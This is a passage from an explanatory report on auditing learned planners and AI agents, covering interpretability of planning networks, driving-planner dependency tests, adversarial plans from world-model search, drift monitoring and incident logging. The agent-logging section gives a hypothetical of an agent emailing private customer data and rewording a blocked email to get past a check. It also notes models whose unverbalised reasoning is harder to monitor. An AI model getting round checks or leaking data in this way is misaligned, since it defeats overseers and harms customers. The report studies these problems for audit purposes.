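The researchers also found a difference between what the developer rewarded and what the network does. Training subtracted 0.1 points for every step, which favours short solutions, and in ordinary games the network usually takes the shorter route. But it has no measure of length. Short routes win because they connect a box to a target sooner. When the researchers set up a puzzle with a 13-step route and a 7-step route, and started the network with each route two squares from completion, it chose the longer one. An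 auditor who watched only ordinary games would have concluded that the network prefers short routes, which is true only when short routes are also the first to connect.

Taufeeque and colleagues do not claim a complete account. They describe the 21 unlabelled channels as not very useful, but the group that contains them still accounts for a 10.5% loss. They cannot explain how the network decides to switch from one box to another. Sometimes moving the player by one square changes the chosen plan for no apparent reason. Four more networks with the same design, trained separately, developed similar channels and weights, so the main findings are not specific to one training run. These findings may not apply to other designs or games.

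An auditor can use this evidence to say where the DRC stores its plan and how it builds one, but not to rule out other influences on its choices.

### Chess networks that look ahead

Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess program. Its network proposes moves, and a separate program normally searches through their consequences. To find out whether the network looks ahead on its own, researchers switched off the search.

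Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, used activation patching. They made a second version of a chess puzzle with a small change, such as a missing piece. They ran the network on both versions, copied its internal activity for one square from the changed version into the original, and measured how much less likely the network became to choose the right move. Copying the activity had little effect for most squares, but an unusually large effect for the square where the player's piece would land on the third move, after the opponent's reply. So the network was using information about a move it had not yet made.

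*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, a 2025 follow-up, extends this to the fifth and seventh moves and finds signs that the network considers several lines of play. The paper puts the limit at about the seventh move, where the probe's accuracy was low but still better than on a random network. The importance of future squares varied widely between types of puzzle, so a result from one type may not hold for another.

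A plan inside the network may also fail to determine the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would choose if its calculation stopped after each of its 15 layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the right move ranked first after a middle layer but not after the last. Almost half ended in checkmate, and in 97% of them the network's own estimate of its winning chances was higher after the right move than after the move it chose.

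Look-ahead worked normally in these positions, but 87.3% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the later layers increasingly favoured safe play. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network's activity to counter this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

Edits to the third move's square affect Leela's output, so its look-ahead passes an intervention test, but another part of the network can still override the result. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a system will follow a safe plan found inside it, or that a harmless output means the network didn't work out a harmful alternative.

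### MuZero and language models

An auditor can print MuZero's search tree, so nobody has to prove that it plans. The positions in the tree are hard to read because DeepMind trained the world model to predict rewards, the value of a position and which moves are promising, and this training doesn't require the model's internal numbers to match a real board. An auditor can see how highly the search rated a line of play, but needs probes and interventions to find out what the model predicted about the pieces. In this respect, an explicit planner may be harder to read than the DRC, whose memory happens to line up with the grid. It may also perform no better, since Bush and colleagues cite a comparison in which DRC networks beat MuZero at Sokoban.

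For language models, the evidence is more scattered. A model writing rhymed verse would benefit from choosing the rhyming word before writing the words that lead up to it. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) cite research that found models internally predicting later words in poetry and in simple block-stacking tasks. They point out that the most detailed explanations of this kind hold only for the prompt studied. An explanation based on a network's weights, like the one for the DRC, covers every input.

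Researchers studying language models also have no board from which to work out which concepts to look for. One partial answer is a tool that reads out whatever concepts are active in a model's middle layers. In work they present as preliminary, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) describe an improved version, the J++ lens, which found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier tools. But reading a concept is only the first of Bush and colleagues' three steps. Karvonen and colleagues also found that similar tools often displayed a cause and its effect without connecting them, which is a reason for caution.

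The need for tools that find a plan inside a trained network is growing, because newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

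### Whether AI agents can repeat the analysis

Taufeeque and colleagues inspected 96 channels by hand. This would not be feasible for a network with millions of channels, so it matters how much of the work AI agents can do. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a trained DRC to six agents running on models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The agents had to find out whether the network forms plans and how those plans guide its behaviour. They worked in a shared environment called Station, without internet access or human help.

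The researchers had divided Bush and colleagues' results into 11 findings. On average, the agents' reports contained 8.33 of these, or 75.8%. The agents did best at probing and less well at explaining how plans form or at altering them. They missed that the network plans both forwards and backwards. Two other agent systems with the same experiment time reported between 6.1% and 19.2% of the findings. These systems often started by probing for unsuitable concepts and never overcame that mistake.

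Station's result depended on a supervising agent and regular self-reviews of progress, which kept the agents from changing topic too early. Without these, the score fell to 57.9%, and the largest losses were in findings about interventions, which auditors need most.

The 75.8% figure probably overstates what agents could do with an unfamiliar planner. The task suggested that the network might have internal plans. Bush and colleagues' paper had been public since 2025, so the models' training data may have included it, and switching off the internet would not prevent that. Chung also co-wrote both papers. The grading looks sound, since an AI grader agreed with one of the original paper's authors on 64 of 66 judgments. On the other hand, stronger successors to the underlying models already exist. An audit team could reasonably let agents search for candidate concepts, then choose the controls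 and check the interventions itself.

### How far this scales

The DRC was a favourable case because it has only about 1.29 million parameters, its memory mirrors the board, and the rules of Sokoban suggest what a plan should contain. Large planners usually lack all these advantages.

The teams with the most experience of large models have lowered their ambitions. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full account of how a network works in terms of its components and their interactions. According to Lindsey, such accounts have proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. It has had more success with tools that translate internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on these tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's team similarly moved away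 from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

The company Goodfire is more optimistic and argues that single neurons in language models are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a forum post by testingthewaters (2026), summarises the evidence. In one test, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, and most neurons seemed to have a single function. The post calls the work impressive but notes that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether it applies to those companies' unpublished designs. Even if it does, a list of what each neuron responds to would not explain how the neurons build a plan. With the DRC, researchers could also read the channels but still had to trace the weights between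 them.

Requiring a complete explanation of every learned planner before it is used would therefore be a mistake, because developers of large planners could not provide one. For a small network with a narrow task and serious consequences, asking the developer to locate the plan and show that altering it changes the network's behaviour is demanding but realistic.

Auditors can still test specific suspicions about larger planners. Suppose a city uses a learned planner to route its ambulances, and an auditor suspects that it avoids certain districts for reasons unrelated to traffic. A probe may show that the network represents the average income of each district. The auditor can then alter that representation, compare the effect with random changes of the same size, and run the planner on matched emergencies in rich and poor districts. If the routes change only when the auditor edits income,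 and the matched emergencies also show that routing depends on income, the city has good grounds to stop using the planner. If editing income doesn't change the routes, the auditor has ruled out one way the network might store income, and the matched emergencies are better evidence of how the planner treats rich and poor districts.

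## Testing what a planner relies on and whether its plans work

An auditor who cannot find a plan inside a network can still test how the planner behaves. A driving planner should respond to things that matter, such as the car ahead, and not to things that tended to be nearby when human drivers braked. A plan that the planner scores highly should also succeed when the system carries it out. Auditors can check both without retraining. Most of the evidence is recent and comes from driving and small robot tasks in simulation.

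### Why closeness to human driving is a poor test

Developers often test driving planners on recordings of human drives. The planner receives the camera images from one moment and outputs a path, and the tester measures the displacement error, which is the average distance between that path and the one the driver took. Researchers call this test open-loop because the planner's output doesn't affect what input it receives next. In a closed-loop test, a simulator carries out each action and gives the planner the resulting situation.

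A planner can get a low displacement error without using any view of the road. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found that the car is going straight in 73.9% of nuScenes, a widely used collection of recorded drives. Continuing straight at the current speed gave an average error of 0.83 metres. A small network that received only the car's own motion and a driving command got 0.35 metres, while VAD, a full planner with cameras, got 0.37. Blanking all of VAD's camera images raised its error only to 0.46 metres, whereas halving the speed reading raised it to 3.19.

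Displacement error is also a poor predictor of closed-loop driving performance. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published results for seven planners and found no significant correlation between the two. UniAD had the lowest displacement error but the second-lowest driving score. A newer open-loop score from the NAVSIM benchmark, which checks whether each plan avoids collisions, stays within road boundaries and makes progress, predicted closed-loop results much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight planners. But one very cautious planner ranked third on this score and fifth in closed-loop tests, which penalise slow driving.

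A smaller average distance from the human path does not always mean better driving. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) reports that one planner's paths were a median of 1.2 metres from the human path in simulated drives that ended in a collision, compared with 2.0 metres in drives it completed. When the researchers smoothed the middle of each planned path, the average error changed by about three centimetres, while the planner's closed-loop score rose from 23.1 to 39.6.

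### Removing one object at a time

*CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from a research institute of the Chinese carmaker Geely, proposes a more direct test of what a planner relies on. The method suits planners that keep a separate internal entry for each detected object, such as a car or pedestrian. The auditor blanks one entry, reruns the planning part of the network and measures how far the planned path moves. The object's influence, I, is this distance divided by the largest movement that blanking any one object in the scene causes, so it lies between 0 and 1.

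High influence is no fault in itself, since a car ahead ought to affect the plan. The auditor therefore also estimates whether the object could physically matter:

ρ = c × max(π, τ) × ω

Here c is the detector's confidence, π is how far the object overlaps the corridor the car will drive through, τ is higher the sooner the two would collide, and ω is a weight for the type of object. The final score combines influence with physical relevance:

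PCR = I × (1 − ρ) × (1 + λσ)

The term σ measures how much the object's influence varies between conditions such as weather or time of day, and λ sets the weight of this variation in the score. A gate then sets the score to 0 for any object with ρ of 0.6 or more. The auditor flags objects that score above 0.5.

Suppose a car ahead has I = 0.90 and ρ = 0.80. The gate sets its score to 0, even though the planner depends on it heavily. A roadside object with I = 0.85, ρ = 0.05, σ = 0.2 and λ = 1 scores 0.85 × 0.95 × 1.2 = 0.97, and the auditor flags it. Ranking the two by influence alone would have made the car look more suspicious.

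Guo and colleagues calculate ρ from geometry because training data cannot always separate causes from coincidences. If the recorded drivers slowed near every mailbox, in all weather, a mailbox would predict braking as reliably as a real hazard.

They tested the method on 400 artificial scenes, using a simple planner with two planted faults. The planner braked for mailboxes in any weather and for billboards only in sunshine. CADET found these faults with an F1 score of 0.92, compared with 0.50 for flagging objects by influence alone. The difference came mostly from false alarms, since 95% of the objects CADET flagged were planted faults, compared with 34% for influence alone. The scenes suited the method, though, because people who build such scenes decide which objects are irrelevant largely by their position, which ρ also measures.

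### What the audit found in a real planner

Guo and colleagues also audited SparseDrive, a public driving planner, on 81 moments from nuScenes. On average, removing a physically relevant object moved the path 9.5 times as far as removing an irrelevant one, so the planner mostly relied on relevant objects. But removing the most influential irrelevant object at each moment moved the path by 4.8% on average, slightly more than the 4.6% for a typical relevant object.

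The second comparison is less alarming than it sounds, because Guo and colleagues audited about 50 objects at each moment, nearly all irrelevant, and the largest of dozens of small effects can look substantial even if most are noise. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, show how large the noise can be. Before removing objects from more than 80,000 simulated scenes, they gave another planner, PlanT 2.0, the same objects in a different order. In the most affected 1% of cases, this alone changed the planned speed by at least 2.0 metres per second or the path by at least 1.5 metres. They then counted an object as relevant only if removing it had a larger effect than that. Guo and colleagues report no comparable baseline. Blanking an object's entry also gives a network an unnatural input, which could shift the path a little whatever the object was.

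When Guo and colleagues removed the flagged objects and reran SparseDrive, its displacement error rose from 0.89 to 0.96 metres and its collision rate from 0.00% to 0.08%. They conclude that these standard measures barely reflect changes in what a planner relies on. The figures could also mean that removing the objects made the plans slightly worse. Only a closed-loop test could show which explanation is right, and they did not run one. For now, CADET is better suited to finding suspicious dependencies than to repairing them.

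The audit covers only objects that the perception system reports. If the system misses a pedestrian, the audit has no entry to blank or score. A planner might also place undue reliance on many objects, each with too little influence to reach the threshold. An auditor who examines single moments cannot estimate σ, which requires the same object in several conditions. Without σ, the roadside object above would score 0.81, still enough to be flagged, but the audit could miss objects whose influence depends on the weather.

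### Who decides what is relevant

ρ is useful only if it is based on a sound definition of relevance. A child standing still on the pavement beside the road is outside the car's corridor and on no collision course, so π and τ are both close to 0, and so is ρ. A planner that sensibly slows down for the child could therefore be flagged. Guo and colleagues mention a similar mistake with slow, distant vehicles that were about to cut in. Someone therefore has to review the flagged objects, or write a standard that covers people who might step into the road.

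Researchers disagree about what such a standard should contain. According to Lusvarghi and Gozalvez, some count an object as relevant if failing to detect it could lead to a collision, and others if it would make a human driver stop or change lane. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez themselves use the object's actual effect on the planner. That is the right way to measure what a planner responds to, but an auditor also needs a standard for what it should respond to. A regulator could reasonably set that standard before testing, since a developer who chose it afterwards could define any awkward dependency as relevant.

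Many planners use attention, a mechanism that assigns weights to inputs when the network combines information from them, and developers sometimes present these weights as a guide to which objects mattered. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez compared the weights with the effect of removing each object. On straight single-lane roads with one relevant object, the best method based on the weights found it 98.3% of the time. With two relevant objects, it found only about 48% of them. At one junction, the weights highlighted a car ahead that was already leaving but not the one crossing the planner's path. Attention maps are easy to produce, but an auditor who can remove objects has little reason to rely on them.

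### Taking a pedestrian out of the picture

An auditor can avoid some of CADET's limits by editing the camera image. If a planner has failed to detect a pedestrian, erasing that pedestrian from the image will leave the plan unchanged, which will expose the failure. This test works even if the planner has no separate entries for objects, though the auditor needs to know that the pedestrian is there.

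Yang, Huang and colleagues did this with six publicly released planners in *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026). They edited two copies of each real camera image, erasing a pedestrian from one and darkening the other to resemble night. A separate detector found the pedestrian in all the originals, 8.5% of the copies with the pedestrian erased and 89.9% of the darkened copies.

In 787 cases, the plan made with the pedestrian erased would have come within a metre of where the person was about to walk. The plan made with the pedestrian visible moved by at least half a metre and gained at least half a metre of clearance in only 15 of those cases (1.9%). Darkening the image moved every planner's path further, on average, than erasing the pedestrian did. Erasing the pedestrian changed displacement error by at most 0.07 metres.

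Some planners avoided collisions for a reason unrelated to the pedestrian. DiffusionDrive, for example, planned paths only half as long as the human driver's, so they rarely reached anyone. A developer who retrained it to drive at a normal pace could remove this protection without noticing.

The 1.9% figure probably overstates the danger. The test was open-loop and covered plans of only 2.5 seconds, so it could not show whether the planner would have braked a moment later. Most of the recorded cars were standing still, and the researchers created many of the cases by setting the planner's speed input to 4 or 8 metres per second, which may not have matched the images. These limitations are less able to explain the lighting result, in which the planner changed course more for a darker picture than for a person in its path. A planner that does this needs a closed-loop test before anyone puts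 it on a road.

The number of images needed depends on the question. Fourteen were enough to establish that lighting affected every planner more than the pedestrian did, but Yang and colleagues estimate that measuring the response to real hazards would take between 57 and 1,326. They also made seven predictions from 88 images of Boston, and four held when tested on 148 images of Singapore, where traffic drives on the other side of the road. The planners ranked in roughly the same order in both cities on two of the measures, but the values changed. A buyer could therefore use a small test to compare planners but should not expect its figures to hold in another city.

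### How a planner searches a world model

A planner can respond to all the right objects and still choose a plan that fails. The risk is greatest when it uses a world model to search for plans, because the search favours plans the model predicts will work, even if those predictions are wrong.

*DINO-WM* (2024) describes a typical system. It turns an image of the present situation and an image of the goal into lists of numbers, then predicts how the first list will change with each action. The cost of a plan with H steps is the squared distance between the predicted final state ẑ_H and the goal z_g:

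C = ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖²

A common way to find a plan with a low cost is the cross-entropy method. With typical settings it works like this:

1. Draw 300 random sequences of actions.
2. Use the world model to predict where each one leads, and calculate its cost.
3. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest cost.
4. Draw 300 new sequences that resemble those 30.
5. Repeat for 30 rounds and return the average of the final distribution.

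*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) uses the same planning method with a different world model. The system carries out only the first few planned actions before planning again, to limit the build-up of prediction errors.

### When more searching makes plans worse

Searching longer can make a planner's plans worse. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) ran the planner's current plan in a simulator after every round of the search. On a task called Wall, in which an agent must go through a door between two rooms, the share of 148 problems solved peaked at 0.56 after 11 rounds, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60. The predicted cost kept falling throughout the standard 30 rounds, so the plans were still improving by the planner's own measure.

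The cause is selection. Some plans have low predicted costs because they reach the goal, and others only because the model's prediction is too optimistic. If 300 equally good plans had independent, normally distributed prediction errors, the cost of the one that looked best would be underestimated by about 2.9 standard deviations on average. Early in a search, real differences between plans are large enough to outweigh these errors. Later, the remaining plans are more alike, so the errors increasingly determine which ones are kept. On Wall, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two plans carried over to their true costs at round 10, but only 44% at round 20.

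Tian and colleagues measure the damage with an adversarial rate:

adversarial rate = problems solved in some round but failed by the final plan / problems solved in some round

On Wall, the planner solved 122 problems in at least one round, but its final plans failed on 64 of them (52%). The researchers tested 13 combinations of world model, task and search method. In seven, the final plans failed on 14% to 68% of the problems the planner had already solved, and in the other six they failed on at most 8%. The seven included all three world models and both search methods (the cross-entropy method and a related method, MPPI).

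This rate can make a planner look worse than it is, because it counts a problem as solved if any one of 30 plans happened to work. On Cube, a task in which a robot arm moves a cube, the rate was 16%, but overall success fell only from 0.68 to 0.64 because the search started solving some problems as it stopped solving others. Reporting success after each round alongside the rate would avoid this confusion.

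Replanning can also hide adversarial plans. On Wall, the standard benchmark stops each search after ten rounds and lets the agent plan again, and success reaches 0.88 after two plans. A developer could fairly publish that figure, but it does not measure how bad a single plan can be. This matters most when a mistake cannot be undone, such as when a robot drops something fragile on its first attempt.

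### Checking a plan against its own prediction

Tian and colleagues tested whether the world model's predicted cost could distinguish final plans that failed from those that worked. The AUC was 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube, barely better than guessing. Measuring how unusual the predicted outcome was did no better (0.47 and 0.46). The search had already adjusted every plan until its predicted ending looked like the goal, so failed and successful plans looked alike.

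Limiting the planner to actions within the range of its training data reduced the adversarial rate on Wall from 52% to 37%. The rate on Cube stayed at 16% because the bad plans combined ordinary actions in sequences that the model mispredicted.

The researchers' repair, which they call a round-trip check, compares each plan with the states the model predicts for it. A small extra network looks at two consecutive predicted states and estimates what the agent must have done to get from one to the other. If this differs from the planned actions, the plan gets a penalty:

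new cost = predicted cost + λ × mismatch

Each step of these world models covers five actions, and many sequences of five lead to the same place. For example, moving left and then up has the same result as moving up and then left. The network therefore estimates only the sum of the five actions. On one task it predicted this sum almost perfectly, while a version that estimated each action separately did no better than always guessing the average.

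| World model and task | Search method | Adversarial rate before repair | Success without the check | Success with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | Cross-entropy | 52% | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 32% | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| LeWorldModel, Reacher | Cross-entropy | 47% | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| LeWorldModel, Cube | Cross-entropy | 16% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| JEPA-WM, PushT | Cross-entropy | 6% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
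| DINO-WM, PointMaze | Cross-entropy | 0% | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The check added only 0.2% to 3.1% to planning time on the two tasks where the researchers measured it. On Cube, it raised success from 0.70 to 0.81 when the arm could replan. A developer should measure the adversarial rate before adding the check, because it can lower success somewhat where the planner was already sound, as the last two rows show. About 50 problems are enough for a first measurement. The gain on Reacher, where a jointed arm has to reach a set position, was small, probably because forces on joints do not simply add up as movements across a floor do.

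The failures on Wall came from an error in the training data. The images showed the agent moving two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions recorded only one. The model learned from both, and although its error on held-back data looked normal, the contradiction led the search to choose actions that were too large. Further training on corrected positions raised success to 0.82, slightly above the 0.76 from the round-trip check. An auditor with only the finished model could have reduced the failures without learning their cause, which access to the training data could have revealed.

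These are small simulated tasks, so the rates do not show how often a warehouse robot or a car would produce an adversarial plan. But the selection effect does not depend on the size of the task, so a developer whose planner searches a learned model has good reason to check for it.

### Whether the model received the right actions

A world model can also get poor results because someone gave it the wrong numbers. Apon, Hasan and Rahman (2026), in *Was the Model Given the Right Action?*, found this problem in Navigation World Models (NWM), a family of models that predict what a robot's camera will show after a series of movements. The public release contains separate code for training the model and for testing its longer predictions, and the two convert the same movement into different numbers:

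- **Direction.** The training code measures each movement from the direction the robot is facing at that point, and the test code from the direction it faced at the start. If the robot turns left and then drives a metre, the training code records a metre forward and the test code a metre to the left.
- **Offset.** The training code adds a constant to every movement, and the test code adds it only to the first.
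- **Angles.** If the robot's heading goes from 179° to 181°, the training code records a turn of 2°. The test code rewrites 181° as −179° and records a turn of −358°.

Apon and colleagues corrected the inputs without changing the model. Across 150 clips, the average difference between predicted and real images fell by 42%, from 0.240 to 0.139 on a scale designed to match human perception. Correcting only the offset made the predictions worse than correcting nothing. The two pieces of code agree on the first movement, so a tester who checked only one step would have found no fault.

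The correction also changed the models' rankings, and the version of NWM that had ranked first of five dropped to fourth. A rival model, EgoWM, appeared slightly more accurate than NWM before the correction and slightly less accurate after it. A buyer who compared these models using the released code could have chosen the wrong one.

The evidence concerns predicted images. In simulated homes, the correction did not measurably improve how well commands were followed or how routes to a goal were chosen. NWM's own planning code also prepares its actions differently, without these errors. Similar faults may be uncommon elsewhere. The researchers looked at 40 other public code repositories and found five mismatches, only one of which might affect a model's evaluation.

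Still, the test takes little enough work to run before judging any world model. The auditor feeds the same movements, including several turns, into both pieces of code and compares the resulting numbers. In a trial with 91 pairs of programs that differed, randomly chosen movements revealed the difference in 90. The researchers' tool, ActRosetta, detected all 91 but identified the exact differences in only 73, so a person will often have to find the cause.

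### What a developer has to provide

Most of these tests need a setting where plans can fail safely, such as a simulator. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) cites tests in which planners with strong open-loop results still collided once other road users reacted to them. But simulator results can also mislead. *LaWanle* (2026) warns that a planner can become too closely fitted to CARLA, a popular driving simulator with game-like images and few scripted scenes. Newer simulators rebuild scenes from recordings of real drives, which makes the images more realistic, but someone still has to check that the simulated drivers behave realistically. For a physical robot or car, it is sensible to add some trials on a closed site. Showing that a failure is rare takes far more trials than finding one example of it.

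Computing the adversarial rate also requires the plan from every round of the search. A planner normally discards these plans, and a vehicle recorder that stores only the final action will not preserve them. Developers can add a test mode that saves each intermediate plan with its predicted cost, which is easy to do while writing the search code.

CADET needs a planner that has a separate entry for each object and can be rerun with one entry blanked. Developers determine whether a planner allows this when they choose its design. If a network goes directly from camera images to a path, auditors have to edit the images, which takes more work and leaves traces in them. Yang and colleagues estimate that such traces accounted for 5% to 17% of the effect they measured.

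Finally, the standard of relevance has to be independent of the system under test and of any repair the developer has made. Guo and colleagues measured stability by deleting every object with a low ρ and checking whether the path moved. A crude repair that had already removed all those objects scored a perfect 1.00, because there was nothing left to delete. The repair had removed 67% of the objects in the scene, most of which had never affected the planner. On artificial scenes, they could replace this measure with one that did not use ρ. Nobody has labelled which objects are irrelevant on real roads, so they had to keep the original measure there, and they treat its results as an upper limit.

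## Logs, monitoring and investigation after deployment

A learned planner can pass every test before release and still fail a year later, because each test covers only one version of the planner under the conditions at the time. Rueß (2022), in *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems*, argues that current safety engineering works only for predictable systems in well-defined settings, usually with a human operator to fall back on, as with an aircraft's autopilot, and cannot certify machines that keep learning in places their developers did not foresee. Someone therefore has to monitor a deployed system, and the system has to keep records that investigators can use when it fails.

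### Why approval before release cannot be final

Inputs can change even when the system does not. A benefit model trained when few people were out of work will receive different claims in a recession. Developers also update models, and a deployer may change a filter, a sensor or a cut-off score while the model stays the same. Claimants also learn which answers speed up a claim, and caseworkers who have seen many sound recommendations may check the next one less carefully.

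The system's own decisions also shape the data it later learns from. Suppose 5% of claims contain errors in each of two districts, and a model sends 800 of an agency's 1,000 investigations to the first district. Investigators will find about 40 errors there and 10 in the second. If the developer retrains the model on these counts, it will treat the first district as four times as error-prone and send even more investigators there. Using error rates among investigated claims instead of counts would fix this example, but it would not help if the agency never investigates claims with low scores, since nobody learns how many of those contain errors. The agency can find out by investigating some claims at random, whatever their score.

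### Measuring drift

One common measure of drift, which banks use for credit models, is the population stability index (PSI). The analyst divides an input into bands and compares each band's share of cases now with its share when the developer tested the model:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose 30% of the claims in the original test came from people with low incomes, 50% from people with middle incomes and 20% from people with high incomes. This month the shares are 50%, 35% and 15%:

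low: 0.20 × ln(0.50 / 0.30) = 0.102

middle: −0.15 × ln(0.35 / 0.50) = 0.054

high: −0.05 × ln(0.15 / 0.20) = 0.014

The PSI is 0.17. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and a value above 0.25 means a large one. This value falls between the two, so the agency should look more closely. But the rule ignores sample size. With ten bands and only 100 new claims, the PSI would average about 0.09 even if nothing had changed.

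The index can also miss serious changes. If a new online form shuts out half of all disabled claimants, so that their share falls from 2% to 1%, the PSI for disability is only 0.007. If parliament raises the income limit for a benefit, the same people may keep applying and the PSI will stay at zero, but the model will refuse people who now qualify. To catch that, the agency must compare decisions with correct outcomes, which may take months to establish.

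Developers can check a planner with a world model more quickly because its sensors record what follows each action. They can track the gap between predicted and actual results and raise an alarm when it grows. This tests only the predictions for plans the system carried out, not for those it rejected.

### What to log for one planner decision

An invented incident illustrates what investigators need. A driverless delivery van comes up behind a parked lorry near a school. Its planner selects a path around the lorry that uses the oncoming lane for 40 metres. At the planned speed of 40 km/h this would take 3.6 seconds, but a separate safety program caps the speed at 20 km/h near schools, which doubles this to 7.2 seconds. A cyclist comes round a bend, and a remote operator presses the stop button. The van halts in the cyclist's lane, and the cyclist hits it and breaks a wrist.

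| Item to log | Entry for this incident | What investigators cannot tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Camera images and detected objects, with times | Whether the van could have detected the cyclist before it pulled out |
| Model and software version | Planner 4.2, map of 3 May | Whether an auditor ever tested this version |
| Random seed, the number that starts the random draws | 88213 | Whether a rerun repeats the same search or a different one |
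| Search budget | 300 plans, ten rounds | Whether the planner missed a safer plan because its search was too short |
| Plans considered, with scores | Overtake 74, wait 71, turn off 58 | Whether it considered waiting, and how close the choice was |
| Plan chosen | Overtake at 40 km/h | Whether the van did what the planner intended |
| Limits applied | Speed capped at 20 km/h | Why overtaking took twice as long as planned |
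| Human override | Stop button pressed at 14:03:09 | Whether the planner or the operator stopped the van in the wrong lane |
| Outcome | Collision, one broken wrist | Which of the day's thousands of decisions led to harm |

With all nine items, investigators can see that the planner compared its options as if the van could drive at 40 km/h. They can then rerun the decision with the cap included and check whether waiting would have scored higher. If the log left out the cap, they might conclude that the planner had misjudged the cyclist, and the developer might retrain it without fixing the real fault.

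Even with the archived model, a rerun may not match exactly, because some processors add numbers in a slightly different order each time, which can change the result when plans have close scores. The van should therefore store at least its highest-scoring plans as well as the seed. It should also keep the log entries for the preceding half minute or so, because earlier decisions put it behind the lorry.

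### Whether software agents leave enough evidence

Language-model agents that send emails, make payments or delete files raise the same problem. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, give the example of a company's agent that reads customer records and emails someone information it should have kept private. To reach a defensible verdict on such a case, they argue, an auditor needs five things from the record:

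- Action recoverability, which means that the record contains each relevant action in enough detail to reconstruct it.
- Lifecycle coverage, which means that it includes retries, approvals and handovers. The agent may have tried to send a different email first, been blocked, and changed the wording to get past the check.
- Policy checkability, which means that an auditor can determine from the record whether the agent obeyed a given rule.
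- Responsibility attribution, which means that an auditor can trace an action back through other agents and tools to the person who started the task.
- Evidence integrity, which means that nobody can alter the record unnoticed.

A long log can still fail these conditions. Suppose an agent takes ten relevant actions and its log records nine of them, but includes only two of the five details needed to reconstruct each. The log's coverage is 90%, but its fidelity is only 40%. If a rule requires a manager's approval for payments and the log has no field for approvals, the auditor can't tell whether the agent broke the rule, however many payments the log records.

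Nian and colleagues rank records by integrity. Anyone can edit the weakest records, the next level only allows additions, and the strongest records use hash chains and digital signatures. In a hash chain, each entry includes a hash of the one before, so changing an entry breaks every later link. Signing a log only after an incident gives much weaker protection, because someone may already have edited it. Signatures also cannot reveal actions that the system never logged.

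The paper divides the available tools into three classes. Detection tools examine code before deployment, enforcement tools check each action as the agent takes it, and tools that recover evidence work with whatever remains afterwards. No single class satisfies all five conditions.

The researchers used a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects to measure the gap in existing software. The scan produced 617 security findings, 44% of them critical. Most (64%) concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the language model. This is indirect evidence, since an insecure program may still keep good logs. The count may also be too high. Only 134 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier, and when the researchers ran a later version of the scanner on another platform, OpenClaw, an automatic review classed 615 of 680 findings as likely false alarms.

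An enforcement program called Aegis intercepts each tool call, allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person, and writes a signed log entry. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, compared with the 1 to 30 seconds a language model typically takes to respond. Aegis records which component acted but not the full chain of delegation behind the action.

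To recover authorship when logs are missing, the researchers tested a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words. An auditor with the key can use the signal to identify which of four to six agents wrote each part of a joint text. The method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens (words or parts of words) correctly. In a harder test without any agent identifiers, agent-level attribution fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%. Other methods reached at most 4.2%, but even 24.5% is too low to justify assigning blame. The developer must also install the signal beforehand, so the method cannot help investigate an agent that lacks it.

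All three tools come from the same research group, and nobody has yet used the five conditions to audit a deployed system from start to finish. But the results show that good logging need not slow an agent down noticeably, so speed alone is not a good reason for a developer to omit it.

### Black boxes for robots

Aircraft have carried flight recorders since 1958, and modern ones store more than 1,000 kinds of measurement. In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an equivalent for robots, the "ethical black box". *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) explains that the box would record the internal states of a robot's decision-making as well as its movements, so that investigators could find out why the robot made a wrong choice.

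In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) turned the proposal into a draft standard. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour. Each entry includes the time on both the robot's clock and the recorder's, in case they differ. When the memory is full, new entries overwrite the oldest, so the size of the memory limits how far back investigators can look. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), flight recorders typically hold 17 to 25 hours, and car recorders as little as 30 seconds.

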